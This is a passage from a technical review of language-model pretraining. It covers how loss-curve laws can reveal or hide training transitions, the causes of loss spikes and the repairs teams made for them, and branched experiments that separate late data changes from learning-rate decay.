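where $t_k$ is the cumulative learning rate. $S$ is the loss still to be removed by learning, and each step injects noise in proportion to $\eta_j^2$, which the kernel $K$ gradually forgets. Integration by parts turns this into something very close to the Multi-Power Law. The formula also fitted loss curves of language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters. Since the two teams arrived at nearly the same law from opposite directions, its general shape is probably right.

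The later changes to the law show that other factors, such as the norm of the weights, can also leave a residual. Liu and colleagues fitted the functional law to four runs, then predicted two runs that used Hyperball, a method that holds each weight matrix at a fixed norm. None of the fitted runs had used it. The root-mean-square error was 0.251 nats with the plain learning rate as input, and 0.021 with the learning rate divided by the weight norm. The first error is much larger than the loss change in most transitions, and it came almost entirely from a setting that the first version of the law ignored.

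Luo and colleagues' constants also hold for only one batch size. Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, instead describe the noise by the ratio of batch size to learning rate. In models of 300 million parameters, runs that changed the batch size and runs that changed the learning rate had nearly the same loss at the same cumulative learning rate, provided this ratio followed the same path. A law fitted to a stepwise schedule also predicted a WSD run. But they used plain gradient descent, so the result may not carry over exactly to Adam. For a run like Marin's, whose batch size tripled, a law that omits batch size will leave a bend in the residual at the step where the batch size changed.

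### How small a change the residual can show

At a loss of 2.8 nats, a mean error of 0.2% is about 0.006 nats. A transition that lowers the loss by less than this cannot be distinguished from the law's errors. Suppose a model learns a skill that matters for one token in a thousand and lowers the loss on those tokens by 2 nats. The probability it assigns to the correct token there rises more than sevenfold (on geometric average), but the average loss falls by only 0.002 nats. The skill would have to affect three tokens in a thousand to reach 0.006 nats. The change would be obvious in the loss on the affected tokens alone, which is one reason to use markers other than the total loss.

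The mean error also understates the problem, because someone searching a curve for anomalies will pick out its largest deviation. The Multi-Power Law's worst errors were 0.4% to 0.7%, or up to about 0.02 nats. A single dip in the residual should be at least that deep before anyone tries to explain it.

Nor is structure in the residual evidence in itself. Luo and colleagues trained the 25-million-parameter model with three random seeds, and the final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.0007 nats. The law's mean error for this model was more than five times as large. Most of the residual must therefore be systematic misfit, which forms smooth waves and humps and does not shrink with more data points. (Liu and colleagues measured much larger differences between seeds, averaging 0.011 nats over the whole curve for different initial weights and 0.016 for a different data order. It is safer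 to measure this spread in the setting at hand than to borrow a figure.)

Abrupt changes are easier to detect than these limits suggest. When the learning rate is constant or changing slowly, the error of a smooth law also changes slowly, so a drop of 0.004 nats within a hundred steps could stand out even if the predicted loss is off by 0.006 nats. This requires frequent loss measurements with little noise, and it doesn't work just after a sudden cut in the learning rate, when the law itself predicts a fast change.

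A law can miss a small transition and still have a high $R^2$, because $R^2$ compares the squared error with the total variance of the curve, and nearly all of that variance comes from the long smooth decline. The figures for the 400-million-parameter model imply that the loss had a standard deviation of about 0.15 nats. If a law missed a dip of 0.01 nats that covered 5% of the curve, the mean squared error would rise by $0.05\times0.01^2=0.000005$. Dividing by $0.15^2$ gives 0.0002, so $R^2$ might fall from 0.9990 to 0.9988, a change too small to notice. Even a law with no decay term reached an $R^2$ of 0.83 in Luo and colleagues' tests, with a mean error of 0.038 nats.

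### Transitions that the fit absorbs

A more serious risk is that fitting the constants will hide the transition. Suppose that in the worked example the model does learn something during the decay, which lowers the final loss by another 0.010 nats. Fitting the law to that run would raise $C$ from 0.411 to about 0.50, and the residual at the end would be zero again. The new value would hardly look suspicious, because Tissue and colleagues' own fits for different models range from 0.25 to 0.46.

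Fitting on other runs doesn't help if every model learns something when its learning rate gets low, because every run used for the fit then contains that gain, and $C$ or $B$ will include it. The method therefore can't find a schedule-dependent transition that happens in every decay. It only finds differences between one run and the runs used for the fit, or changes too sharp for the formula to capture.

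The same is true of gradual intrinsic transitions, because a power law can be the sum of many separate ones. In Li and colleagues' model, each feature is a small task, and the error on it falls exponentially at its own rate. Thousands of these curves add up to a smooth power law. Li and colleagues expect something similar when the individual curves have other shapes. A flat residual is therefore compatible with a long series of transitions, each too small to see.

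The residual cannot show early transitions because both laws replace warmup with a single number. Luo and colleagues use batches of 128 sequences of 4,096 tokens and a warmup of 2,160 steps. For those batches, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads form at about step 550. The low learning rate may delay this transition, but it probably still happens before the fitted part of the curve begins. If so, the residual would not show the formation of induction heads, which is the best-established intrinsic transition in language models.

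Both laws also assume that the data stay the same. Tissue and colleagues state this condition and exclude data changes when they apply their law to continued pretraining. If a run switches to better text as the decay begins, the residual combines the effect of the new text, any error in the decay term and any real transition, with no way to separate them. A later section covers laws that include data quality. Longer runs and higher peak learning rates also add error. For the 25-million-parameter model, the Multi-Power Law's $R^2$ fell from 0.9975 at a peak of 0.0003 to 0.9940 at 0.0006.

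Wang and colleagues argue that the noise, the schedule and what the model represents all change together in a real language model, so their separate roles are hard to identify from the loss curve alone. They therefore used a simplified model.

### Fitting without the suspected boundary

The constants should come from data that can't contain the suspected transition. The best source is other runs with the same model size, batch size and data mixture, but with learning rates that decay at different times. A transition that comes after a fixed amount of training will then fall at different points relative to the decay, so the decay term can't be fitted to it. These runs can be fairly short. Luo and colleagues predicted the final loss of a 128,000-step run from two runs of 24,000 steps, with an error of 0.007 nats.

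If there are no other runs, researchers can leave out a window around the boundary and fit the rest of the curve. This works for a boundary in the middle of a cosine run but not for the decay of a WSD run. $S_2$ is zero throughout the constant phase, so the decay constant $C$ can't be estimated from the loss before the decay. It has to be estimated from another run or from an earlier trial decay.

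Leaving out a window can also hide a lasting change. If the loss drops by 0.01 nats at the boundary and stays lower, a curve fitted to both sides will bend slightly to absorb part of the drop. Fitting only the earlier part and extrapolating avoids this, though the prediction gets less certain with distance. Repeating the procedure at several points where no change is suspected shows how large the residuals normally are. If they reach 0.008 nats at those points, a residual of 0.008 nats at the suspected boundary is not evidence of a change.

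A measured loss curve can also replace the formula. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) predicts the loss by taking the curve from a real run with a constant learning rate and correcting it for the schedule with a single fitted constant. The same value of that constant worked across schedules, model sizes and training lengths, although the models were trained on images.

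Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, used a smaller model's loss curve as the reference for a large run. Theirs is the clearest case of a residual revealing something that was not visible in the raw loss. They trained models of different sizes with the same schedule shape and the same number of tokens per parameter, and matched how long the weights retain past updates as a fraction of the run. The loss curves then nearly coincide once each is divided by its final loss. The final loss of an unfinished run is unknown, so they chose the divisor that best aligned its curve with the smallest model's between 25% and 50% of training, which kept later changes in the loss from affecting the fit.

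Bergsma and colleagues trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 234 tokens per parameter, or about 420 billion tokens. A rise in the smoothed loss became visible only after 90% of training. When they compared the loss curve with that of the 500-million-parameter model, they could see the two separate from about 60%, some 125 billion tokens earlier. The run had been restarted on a new allocation of computers at that point. The late rise had suggested that repeated data was the cause, but the earlier separation pointed to the restart. By testing different batch sizes, they traced the fault to a numerical error in the code that computed the loss. After they fixed the error and resumed from before the separation, the run closely followed the smaller model's curve.

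So the residual showed when the change happened, but finding the cause required the list of imposed events and further experiments. Other departures in the same family had more ordinary explanations. Runs with 20 tokens per parameter differed slightly at the start, which Bergsma and colleagues attributed to warmups that took up different shares of training. In the larger models with 234 tokens per parameter, the training loss fell below the reference late in the run. From the training curve alone, this could have been mistaken for a new stage of learning, but the loss on held-out text stayed where expected.

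Using a reference run also has a limitation, because the reference goes through transitions too. If both models make the same transition at the same fraction of training, the subtraction removes it. If they make it at different fractions, the residual contains two features, one of which comes from the reference. Comparing the run with two references of different sizes would show which feature that is.

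## Loss spikes and recoveries

In a loss spike, the training loss rises suddenly, often for only a few steps, and then usually returns to about its old level. Loss laws predict a smooth curve, so a spike leaves an obvious residual. The recovery can be the run's fastest drop in loss and is easy to mistake for rapid learning. Trainers often respond to a spike by rewinding or changing the run, which adds imposed events where the curve is hardest to read.

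### What a spike looks like

*K2-V2* (2025), the report on the K2 Team's earlier 70-billion-parameter model, measures how unusual a loss $y_t$ is with the score

$$z_t=\frac{y_t-m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t},$$

where $m_t$ is the median loss over the latest 1% of the run and $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of those losses from the running median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the noise follows a normal distribution. The team count a score above 5 as a spike.

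The largest *K2-Horizon* model had spikes of very different sizes. In one, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and training continued unaffected. That jump was about 15 times the size of ordinary fluctuations at that point, which were about 0.012 nats. Another spike began at step 84,114 and took the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4. The loss stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still too high when that branch ended, 433 steps after the spike began. Most spikes were more like the first. In the final record of the run's first phase, half lasted four steps or fewer.

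The gradient norm gives little warning of a loss spike. The K2 Team found that a raised gradient norm was associated with a higher chance of a spike only in the last ten steps before it, and those steps may already be part of the spike. In Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, the size of the optimiser's updates jumped before the gradient norm and the loss did.

The bump in the loss curve when induction heads form, described two sections below, is a short period when the loss falls faster. The loss doesn't rise first, and the model keeps the improvement.

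### How Adam can cause a spike

The preconditioned sharpness can cross its stability limit of about $38/\eta$ long after warmup, even at a constant learning rate. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, traced one cause to Adam's running average of squared gradients,

$$v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 .$$

As one part of the network learns its task, its gradients shrink, $v_t$ falls and the preconditioned sharpness rises, even if the curvature of the loss stays the same. Once this sharpness crosses the stability limit, the weights start to oscillate and the gradients grow again. At first they are still smaller than the older gradients in the average, so $v_t$ keeps falling, the instability worsens and the loss jumps. Eventually the gradients are large enough to raise $v_t$, the updates shrink and the loss recovers.

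Bai and colleagues showed the delay by training a single weight on the loss $\tfrac12w^2$. With $\beta_2=0.99$, training crossed the limit at step 782, but $v_t$ kept falling until step 845. With a much shorter memory for both of Adam's averages, they saw only small oscillations.

A larger $\beta_2$ makes $v_t$ respond more slowly to changes in gradient size. Suppose the gradient suddenly grows to ten times $\sqrt{v_t}$. With $\beta_2=0.999$, one step raises $v_t$ by about 10% and reduces the factor that scales the updates by 5%. With $\beta_2=0.95$, $v_t$ becomes almost six times as large and the factor falls by 59%.

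The same mechanism appeared in a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens. The training loss spiked several times with $\beta_2=0.999$ and fewer times with lower values. In the spike that Bai and colleagues examined closely, the preconditioned curvature along the gradient exceeded the limit. Curvature along the gradient predicts spikes better than the largest curvature across all directions, because an unstable direction has little effect until the gradient points along it.

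Lag in Adam probably isn't the whole explanation for spikes in large runs. The K2 Team used $\beta_2=0.95$, and their largest model still had 267 spikes in its first training phase, counting repeats on abandoned branches.

A change imposed on training can also expose the lag in $v_t$. *COPUS* (2026), a study of changing the batch size during training, raised the learning rate whenever the batch grew. For a few steps afterward, $v_t$ still reflected the old gradients, so the updates were too large. The loss spiked briefly and recovered without intervention.

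### Growing scores and unusual batches

A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the loss doesn't penalize drift in the average logit. This wouldn't matter much with plain gradient descent, because the gradients of the output weights sum to zero across the vocabulary. But Adam rescales the gradient for each token differently, so its updates no longer sum to zero and the average can drift.

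The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that it can ruin training in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.03 apart between 4 and 8, but 2 apart between 256 and 512. In the higher range, two logits that differ by 1 can therefore be rounded to the same value, even though one token should be 2.7 times as probable as the other.

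Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens and changed only the precision of the output layer. Runs that stored and computed this layer in BF16 failed first. Runs that stored it in 32 bits but computed it in BF16 failed later, and none of the five runs with full 32-bit precision failed. The failures came after long periods of apparently healthy training and did not reverse. These results are strong evidence about the mechanism, but the peak learning rate was 0.1, hundreds of times higher than in large runs. The team cautions that the results may not fully transfer.

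Attention scores can grow too. An attention head computes them by comparing a query vector with a key vector for each earlier token. If these vectors become very long, the head may put nearly all its attention on one token, and a small change in the network's weights can shift that attention to another. QK-Norm, the normalisation that Marin added at step 80,000, prevents this by fixing the scale of both vectors.

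Unusual text can trigger a spike in a model that is already vulnerable. In a 162-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found one prediction with a loss of 610 nats. Replacing the token before it with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7 nats. A few very bad predictions are enough to cause a spike, since losses of 100 nats on 0.2% of tokens add 0.2 nats to the average.

Removing high-loss text from training can still leave a model prone to spikes. When Chen and colleagues skipped the batches with high losses and restored an earlier optimiser state, new spikes soon followed. Adding learnable scaling factors to the normalisation layers prevented these brief spikes in all five pairs of runs, without changing the data.

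Google's training of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, provided a similar clue in 2022. *COPUS* reports that the team saw about 20 spikes and handled each by restarting about 100 steps earlier and skipping the batch that had triggered it. Chen and colleagues report that the same batches caused no spike when the team replayed them from different checkpoints.

The learning-rate schedule seems to affect when spikes happen. In *K2-V2*, which used a cosine schedule, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training, as did 91% of those in the smallest *K2-Horizon* model, which also used a cosine schedule. In the runs with a constant learning rate, the share was between 43% and 67%, compared with the 40% that an even spread would give. The smallest model also differs in other ways, so the schedule may not explain the whole difference, but a lack of spikes in the final third of a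 cosine run may only reflect the low learning rate.

### What the repairs leave in the record

| Response to a spike | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|
| Rewind to an earlier checkpoint | Step numbers repeat, and the spike disappears from the final record |
| Skip or postpone batches | The model has seen different text from what its step count suggests |
| Lower the learning rate | The loss drops as noise falls, then improves more slowly |
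| Clip gradients or updates | Some steps get smaller, possibly outside spikes as well |
| Change the optimiser | New running averages, often with a new warmup |
| Change the architecture | The loss jumps and then falls quickly |

Many teams intervene only after wide spikes. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, reports that narrow spikes have minimal impact, while wide ones can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. If a checkpoint is saved during a wide spike, an ability will seem to vanish and return at the next checkpoint. When the Ling team detected a spike, they skipped the update and put its data back into later batches at random. If the spike continued, they lowered the learning rate for the affected step. *COPUS* notes that the trainers of OPT, a 2022 model from Meta, also lowered the learning rate when they restarted training.

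The K2 Team automated their restarts. Their software flagged a spike when the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeded 1.2 at least once. It then resumed training from the latest checkpoint before the spike, though engineers sometimes went back to an earlier one. Of the 267 spikes in the first phase, 184 were on branches that the team later abandoned, so the final record contains fewer than a third of them and makes the run look much more stable than it was.

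Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from step 199,500 ten times. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. Rewinding to step 196,000, which meant repeating 117 billion tokens of training, got the run past this point without a spike. More spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The team resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before rewinding to step 200,000, which got the run past that stretch.

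If each replay used the same batches, as seems likely, those batches alone can't explain the first spike. The deeper rewind probably worked because small numerical differences built up over 3,500 steps and gave the model slightly different weights and optimiser averages. The later spikes suggest that the underlying weakness was still there.

Marin had to change the model itself to deal with loss spikes in its 32-billion-parameter run in the summer of 2025. The loss recovered quickly from many of them, but Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) dates the persistent spikes to around step 70,000. Marin had already cut the limit on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2, but the norm was typically about 0.2, so this probably shrank many ordinary gradients. The lower limit made the spikes milder but didn't stop them. Marin's log of the repair describes a later spike after which the loss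 settled on a higher plateau.

Marin tried several repairs from step 80,000. Rebuilding the optimiser state helped for only a few thousand steps. Switching to Muon gave a lower loss at first, which Marin attributes to an unfinished warmup for the weights that Adam still handled, but that run later failed too. Adding QK-Norm caused a one-time rise in the loss that disappeared after about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes stopped.

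This suggests that the attention layers were the source. The new warmup that came with the change can't plausibly explain why training was stable for the next 80,000 steps, since it lowered the learning rate for only 1,000 steps.

The recovery is an example of a misleading fall in the loss. After ten billion tokens, or about 300 steps at Marin's batch size, the learning rate had reached only 30% of its peak. The loss fell both because the model was relearning how to use its attention heads and because the lower learning rate reduced the noise. It briefly dipped below the level where it later settled, which Marin attributes to the warmup.

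### The rerun test

To find out what caused a spike and whether it changed the model, trainers can go back to a checkpoint before it, restore the optimiser state and run three kinds of branch:

- exact replays, with the same data and learning rate
- the same data with the learning rate halved until the spike would have passed, then restored
- the original learning rate with the same batches in a different order.

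The exact replays show how often the spike returns when nothing is changed. If it returns in five out of six replays, as in the K2 run, a single lower-rate branch has about a one-in-six chance of avoiding the spike even if the lower rate has no effect. The chance that two such branches both avoid it is about one in 36, assuming the outcomes are independent. If batches are reordered only within a fixed window, say 2,000 steps, every branch has seen the same text by the end of the window.

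| Lower learning rate | Reordered data | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No spike | Spike at about the same step | Instability in the weights or optimiser |
| No spike | Spike moves with one batch | That batch, in a model near its stability limit |
| Spike | Spike moves with one batch | Unusual or damaged data |
| Spike | Spike at about the same step | A deeper weakness, such as growing logits, or a software fault |
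| No spike | No spike | Unclear without more replays |

Halving the learning rate should prevent a spike that barely crosses the stability limit. If spikes persist in both kinds of branch, trainers can compute the output layer in 32 bits, or start from an earlier checkpoint in case the one they chose was already unstable. Changing the random seed can be a similar check. A researcher's note, *Loss Spikes with NoPE Positional Embedding*, describes a one-billion-parameter model with no information about token positions. Its loss spiked and never recovered, and this happened again in the same region with a different seed. Runs with even a little position information were much more stable, so the architecture is a more likely cause than one bad batch.

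Even when the cause of a spike is known, trainers need to compare the recovered run with branches that avoided the spike to tell whether it had a lasting effect. They can compare the runs' losses on fixed text from several domains, along with internal measures such as attention patterns and weight norms. Before the comparison, all the runs should either return to the same learning rate for enough steps to let the noise settle, or go through the same short decay. A branch that spends 500 steps at half the learning rate also falls behind in cumulative learning rate, by the equivalent of about 250 steps at the full rate.

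If the recovered run matches the other branches, the spike was an imposed change with no lasting effect. If it does worse on fixed text by more than the exact replays differ from each other, the spike did damage. If every branch develops the same new ability, with or without a spike, the spike merely coincided with an intrinsic transition or an effect of the data. A spike would count as starting a new regime only if the recovered run has an ability or internal structure that the other branches still lack much later in training. If lowering the learning rate prevents this change, it would be a schedule-dependent transition.

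This comparison requires more than one checkpoint. During midtraining of the 3.7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next, with no spike in the loss. Looking at that checkpoint alone would have suggested serious damage.

Three branches of 2,000 steps each would total 1.3% of the pretraining steps for the largest K2 model. The team already had spike-free branches from rewinding the run, but they abandoned the branches that spiked. The spiking branch from step 84,114 ended before its loss recovered, so there is no recovered model to compare with the final run. Continuing such a branch for a few thousand steps would complete the test.

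### Can a spike change a model for good?

Spikes can do lasting harm. Marin's higher plateau is one case. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports another, in models trained on molecules, where the loss stepped upwards and did not recover without intervention. The model's internal structure also changed. Immediately after the step, the variation among the largest eigenvalues of the feed-forward weights collapsed, while that of the attention weights stayed about the same.

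The argument that loss spikes have lasting benefits rests mostly on theory and small models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two weights, where the loss forms a valley that is steeper in some places than others. At a learning rate of 0.95, training is stable only where the curvature is below $2/0.95=2.11$. When the weights start in a steeper part, they bounce between the walls and the loss rises tenfold within two steps. They then settle where the curvature is 2.01. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the theory of such jumps, known as catapults, to training with noisy gradients.

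Bai and colleagues saw four kinds of loss spike in a transformer trained on 1,800 examples. After some spikes the test loss fell rapidly, after others it stopped improving, and the rest either made no difference or ruined the model. All four kinds began when training crossed the stability limit, so identifying the mechanism isn't enough to predict the outcome. The helpful spikes came when the model had memorised its training data but did poorly on the test data. Large language models see much of their text only once or a few times, so they have less memorisation for a spike to undo.

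Small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic also show repeated loss spikes called slingshots. Researchers have studied these in connection with grokking, a late jump from memorising to generalising. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) attributes the spikes to low numerical precision. Chen and colleagues point out that a search for slingshots in GPT training found none, although it did find abnormal growth in the logits.

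Evidence so far from large-scale training suggests that spikes have no lasting effect if the loss recovers. *BioMatrix* (2026) continued the pretraining of language models on text, biological sequences and molecular structures for about 36,400 steps. The team tested checkpoints before and after each prominent spike and found essentially the same loss on held-out data. But this doesn't show how much the model would have improved without the spike, and checkpoints with equal losses could still differ internally. Settling either point would require a comparison run that branches off before the spike and avoids it.

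*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists whether spikes in large runs are catapults as an open question. If they are, the recovered model should have lower sharpness than the spike-free branches at the same learning rate. That difference might not last, because sharpness closely follows the learning rate.

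## Late changes of data and how to separate them from decay

Trainers plan the biggest change near the end of a run, when they usually switch to their best data and start decaying the learning rate at the same step. To find out how much each contributes, they can branch from the checkpoint just before the change and vary the data and the learning-rate schedule separately. Experiments of this kind show that the value of new data depends heavily on the learning rate used to train on it.

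### Why the best data come last

Good data are scarce. The best-rated part of FineMath, a collection of mathematical web text, holds about 10 billion tokens, enough for only 300 training steps of the largest K2-Horizon model. Trainers have to choose when to use such a collection in a run of several trillion tokens.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, give a theoretical reason to use it at the end. They extend the loss law of Li and colleagues so that data quality can change during the run:

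$$E(t)\asymp t^{-s}+\eta\int_0^t K(t-\tau)\,\frac{\sigma^2(\tau)}{b(\tau)}\,d\tau,\qquad K(u)=(u+1)^{-(2-1/\beta)} .$$

Here $E$ is the loss above its lowest possible value, up to constant factors, and $t$ is the cumulative learning rate. The parameters $s$ and $\beta$ describe the task. As in the original law, the first term is what the model still has to learn and the second is noise that fades with time. The noise now also depends on the batch size $b$ and on $\sigma^2$, which measures the errors in the training text. With $\beta=2$, noise that entered 99 units of $t$ before the end counts a thousandth as much as noise that enters at the end. If the batch size is constant, the cleanest text should therefore come last.

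The formula also implies that a switch to cleaner data can cause the same kind of drop in the loss as the start of decay. Halving the error variance of the text lowers the second term exactly as much as doubling the batch size would, and a larger batch acts much like a lower learning rate. But the law treats quality only as a lack of noise, so it leaves out anything the model could learn from the new text but not from the old.

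The *Index SLM Technical Report*, which describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model trained at the video company Bilibili, gives a simpler reason for making both changes together. The loss falls fastest during a WSD decay, and the team believed that curated data are most valuable late in training, so they tried to combine the two advantages.

A drawback of this combination is that the model trains on the best text when each token changes the weights least. Zhu and colleagues credit *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) with identifying this problem. That paper ordered the training data by quality, and its remedies were a milder decay or averaging the weights.

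### Four branches from one checkpoint

A crossed design separates the effects of the data change from those of learning-rate decay. It uses four branches, one for each combination of old or new data with or without decay. All four start from the last checkpoint before either change and train for the same number of tokens.

| | Constant learning rate | Decaying learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | $Y_{OC}$ | $Y_{OD}$ |
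| New data | $Y_{NC}$ | $Y_{ND}$ |

Each $Y$ is a final measurement, such as a benchmark score or the loss on fixed text, and $Y_{ND}$ belongs to the run as planned. The new data have one effect at a constant learning rate and another under decay:

$$D_C=Y_{NC}-Y_{OC},\qquad D_D=Y_{ND}-Y_{OD}.$$

The interaction is the difference between them, $I=D_D-D_C$. The decay also has two effects, $Y_{OD}-Y_{OC}$ on old data and $Y_{ND}-Y_{NC}$ on new, and these differ by the same $I$. The total change compared with simply training on is

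$$Y_{ND}-Y_{OC}=D_C+(Y_{OD}-Y_{OC})+I .$$

When $I$ is close to zero, the first two terms are the separate contributions of the data and the decay.

Zhu and colleagues ran a close relative of this design, changing the batch size instead of the learning rate. They used a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token (here 2.4 billion out of 15 billion). From a checkpoint at 1.2 trillion tokens, they trained for another 108 billion on either the pretraining or the midtraining data. The batch size either stayed at 4k or grew from 4k to 8k. These are the average scores over 14 benchmarks:

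| | Constant batch | Growing batch | Effect of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 32.60 | 33.79 | +1.19 |
| New data | 46.68 | 47.71 | +1.03 |
| Effect of new data | +14.08 | +13.92 | −0.16 |

The interaction, in the bottom right cell, is tiny, so the two effects are nearly additive, and the new data account for about 14 of the 15.1 points. But doubling the batch is a much milder change than a full decay, so this doesn't show that the effects of decay and new data are additive too. The interaction is also larger on some individual tests than in the average. On GSM8K, doubling the batch added 2.2 points with old data and 0.2 with new. On MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, it added 0.2 points with old data and 1.7 with new. Each cell is a single run, so some of these differences may be chance.

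An interaction is noisier than a simple effect because it combines four runs instead of two. If the results of single runs vary independently with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a simple effect has a standard deviation of $1.4\sigma$ and an interaction has one of $2\sigma$. Detecting an interaction therefore takes twice as many repeats of each branch as detecting a simple effect of the same size with the same confidence.

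The branches must match in everything else. If one gets a fresh optimiser, all four should. The old-data branches need text that the model hasn't seen, or they will measure the effect of repetition. Every branch needs the same fixed test text.

Trainers can also compare the branches throughout the phase instead of only at the end. The old-data branch with decay is a good reference for the planned run because it has the same falling noise floor. Subtracting its loss on fixed text from the planned run's loss on the same text removes most of the effect of decay without a loss law. A bend that remains in the difference comes from the new data or from the interaction between that data and the decay.

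For an ability that is present in some branches and absent in others, the pattern suggests a cause:

| Where the ability appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All four branches | Further training was enough, as an intrinsic transition would require |
| Both branches with new data | The new data taught it |
| Both branches with decay | The low learning rate revealed or produced it |
| Only new data with decay | It needs both |
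| Only new data at a constant rate | The decay cut the learning short |

If the ability appears in both decay branches, averaging checkpoints from the constant-rate branches helps to tell whether noise had merely hidden it.

### Two schedules that both decay

The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes four runs, one for each combination of a cosine or WSD schedule with one of two data plans. In one plan the mixture stayed the same, and in the other the share of curated data rose for the last 10% of training, which was also the WSD decay phase. The team averaged scores on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

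WSD with more curated data scored best, at 38.10, ahead of both plain WSD and cosine with curated data. Adding curated data raised the score under WSD but lowered it slightly under cosine, so the interaction between data and schedule is positive regardless of the sizes of the two effects.

These four runs don't separate data from decay, because both schedules decay. The report illustrates both schedules with learning rates that end at a tenth of the peak. With those rates, the cosine schedule is already down to 12% of its peak when the curated data are introduced, and it averages 11% from then on. A linear WSD decay averages 55% over the same steps. The runs therefore compare training on the new data at a fairly high learning rate with training on them at a very low one. Measuring the effect of decay itself would require a branch that stays at the constant rate.

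The team suggest that a model needs time to adapt to new data and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this. That is plausible, but the drop under cosine was small, and Yano and colleagues' results showed that benchmark averages are noisy.

A second experiment in the report isolates the effect of instruction data more cleanly. The team started two branches from the same constant-rate checkpoint and decayed the learning rate over 50,000 steps in both. Both branches had extra curated text, but in one, 7% of the data were instructions with answers. The instruction data raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 43.8 to 51.2, and the GSM8K score from 12.8 to 28.9. The score on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, fell from 63.2 to 57.8.

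Scores in both branches also rose sharply as the decay phase began. In the branch with instructions, a change to 7% of the data produced a large part of the rise, but a reader who saw only that branch could credit all of it to the decay. Comparing the branches doesn't show how much of the rest came from the decay and how much from the curated text, because both branches introduced the two together.

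### A ranking that reverses with the learning rate

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) is the most thorough test so far, with more than 250 runs. One set of runs started from a 630-million-parameter dense model (one that uses every parameter for every token), which had trained on 200 billion tokens of web text at a constant learning rate after warmup. These runs continued training for 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens. The other set used a 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, usually trained on 40 billion tokens first and then on another 4 or 10 billion.

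The new data were the FineMath text, and each comparison fixed how much of it the model would read. For the dense model it made up 10%, 25% or 47.75% of the continued training. The researchers varied when the model read it. If $\alpha$ is the new data's share of all tokens and $g$ their share of the mixture once they arrive, a continuation of $T$ steps has to introduce them at step

$$T\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{g}\right).$$

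When new data make up 10% of the continuation, they start at step 9,000 if they are unmixed and at step 5,000 if the mixture is 20% new. If the mixture is 10% new ($g=10\%$), the new data are spread evenly over the whole continuation.

The best timing for the new data depended on the learning-rate schedule. When the learning rate decayed linearly over the whole continuation to a fiftieth of its peak, the dense model reached a lower final loss on held-out FineMath text with the new data spread out in a 20% mixture (1.611 nats) than with pure new data at the end (1.679). When the learning rate stayed constant, pure new data at the end gave the lowest loss, 1.542.

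The mixture-of-experts runs with 4 billion further tokens, a quarter of them new, cover all four combinations of new-data timing and learning rate. Every branch trains on the same amount of new data.

| Loss on FineMath text (nats) | Constant learning rate | Decay over the whole continuation | Effect of decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data spread evenly | 1.6370 | 1.6349 | −0.0021 |
| New data only at the end | 1.6176 | 1.7338 | +0.1162 |
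| Effect of moving them to the end | −0.0194 | +0.0989 | +0.1183 |

Compared with the top left cell, moving the new data to the end lowers the loss by 0.019 nats, and decaying the learning rate alone lowers it by 0.002. Making both changes raises the loss by 0.097, whereas it would fall by about 0.021 if the effects were additive.

This is far larger than the variation between runs. The researchers repeated six configurations with different or reordered training examples, and the largest standard deviation was 0.0019 nats. The repeats all started from the same checkpoint, so they don't measure how much separately pretrained models would differ. But the reversal also appeared when the continuation started from earlier checkpoints of the same run, at 20 and 30 billion tokens.

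In these runs, the learning-rate decay began long before the late data was introduced, whereas the usual practice is to start both together. The researchers tested the usual practice separately, and those results appear below.

### Why the gain has no single data share

The table above shows why it can be meaningless to ask what share of a change is due to the data. Suppose we move from the top left cell to the bottom right by changing one thing at a time. If we change the data first, the new data lower the loss by 0.019 nats and the decay then raises it by 0.116. If we apply the decay first, it lowers the loss by 0.002 nats and the new data then raise it by 0.099. The same four losses therefore make the decay look harmful in the first order and the data look harmful in the second.

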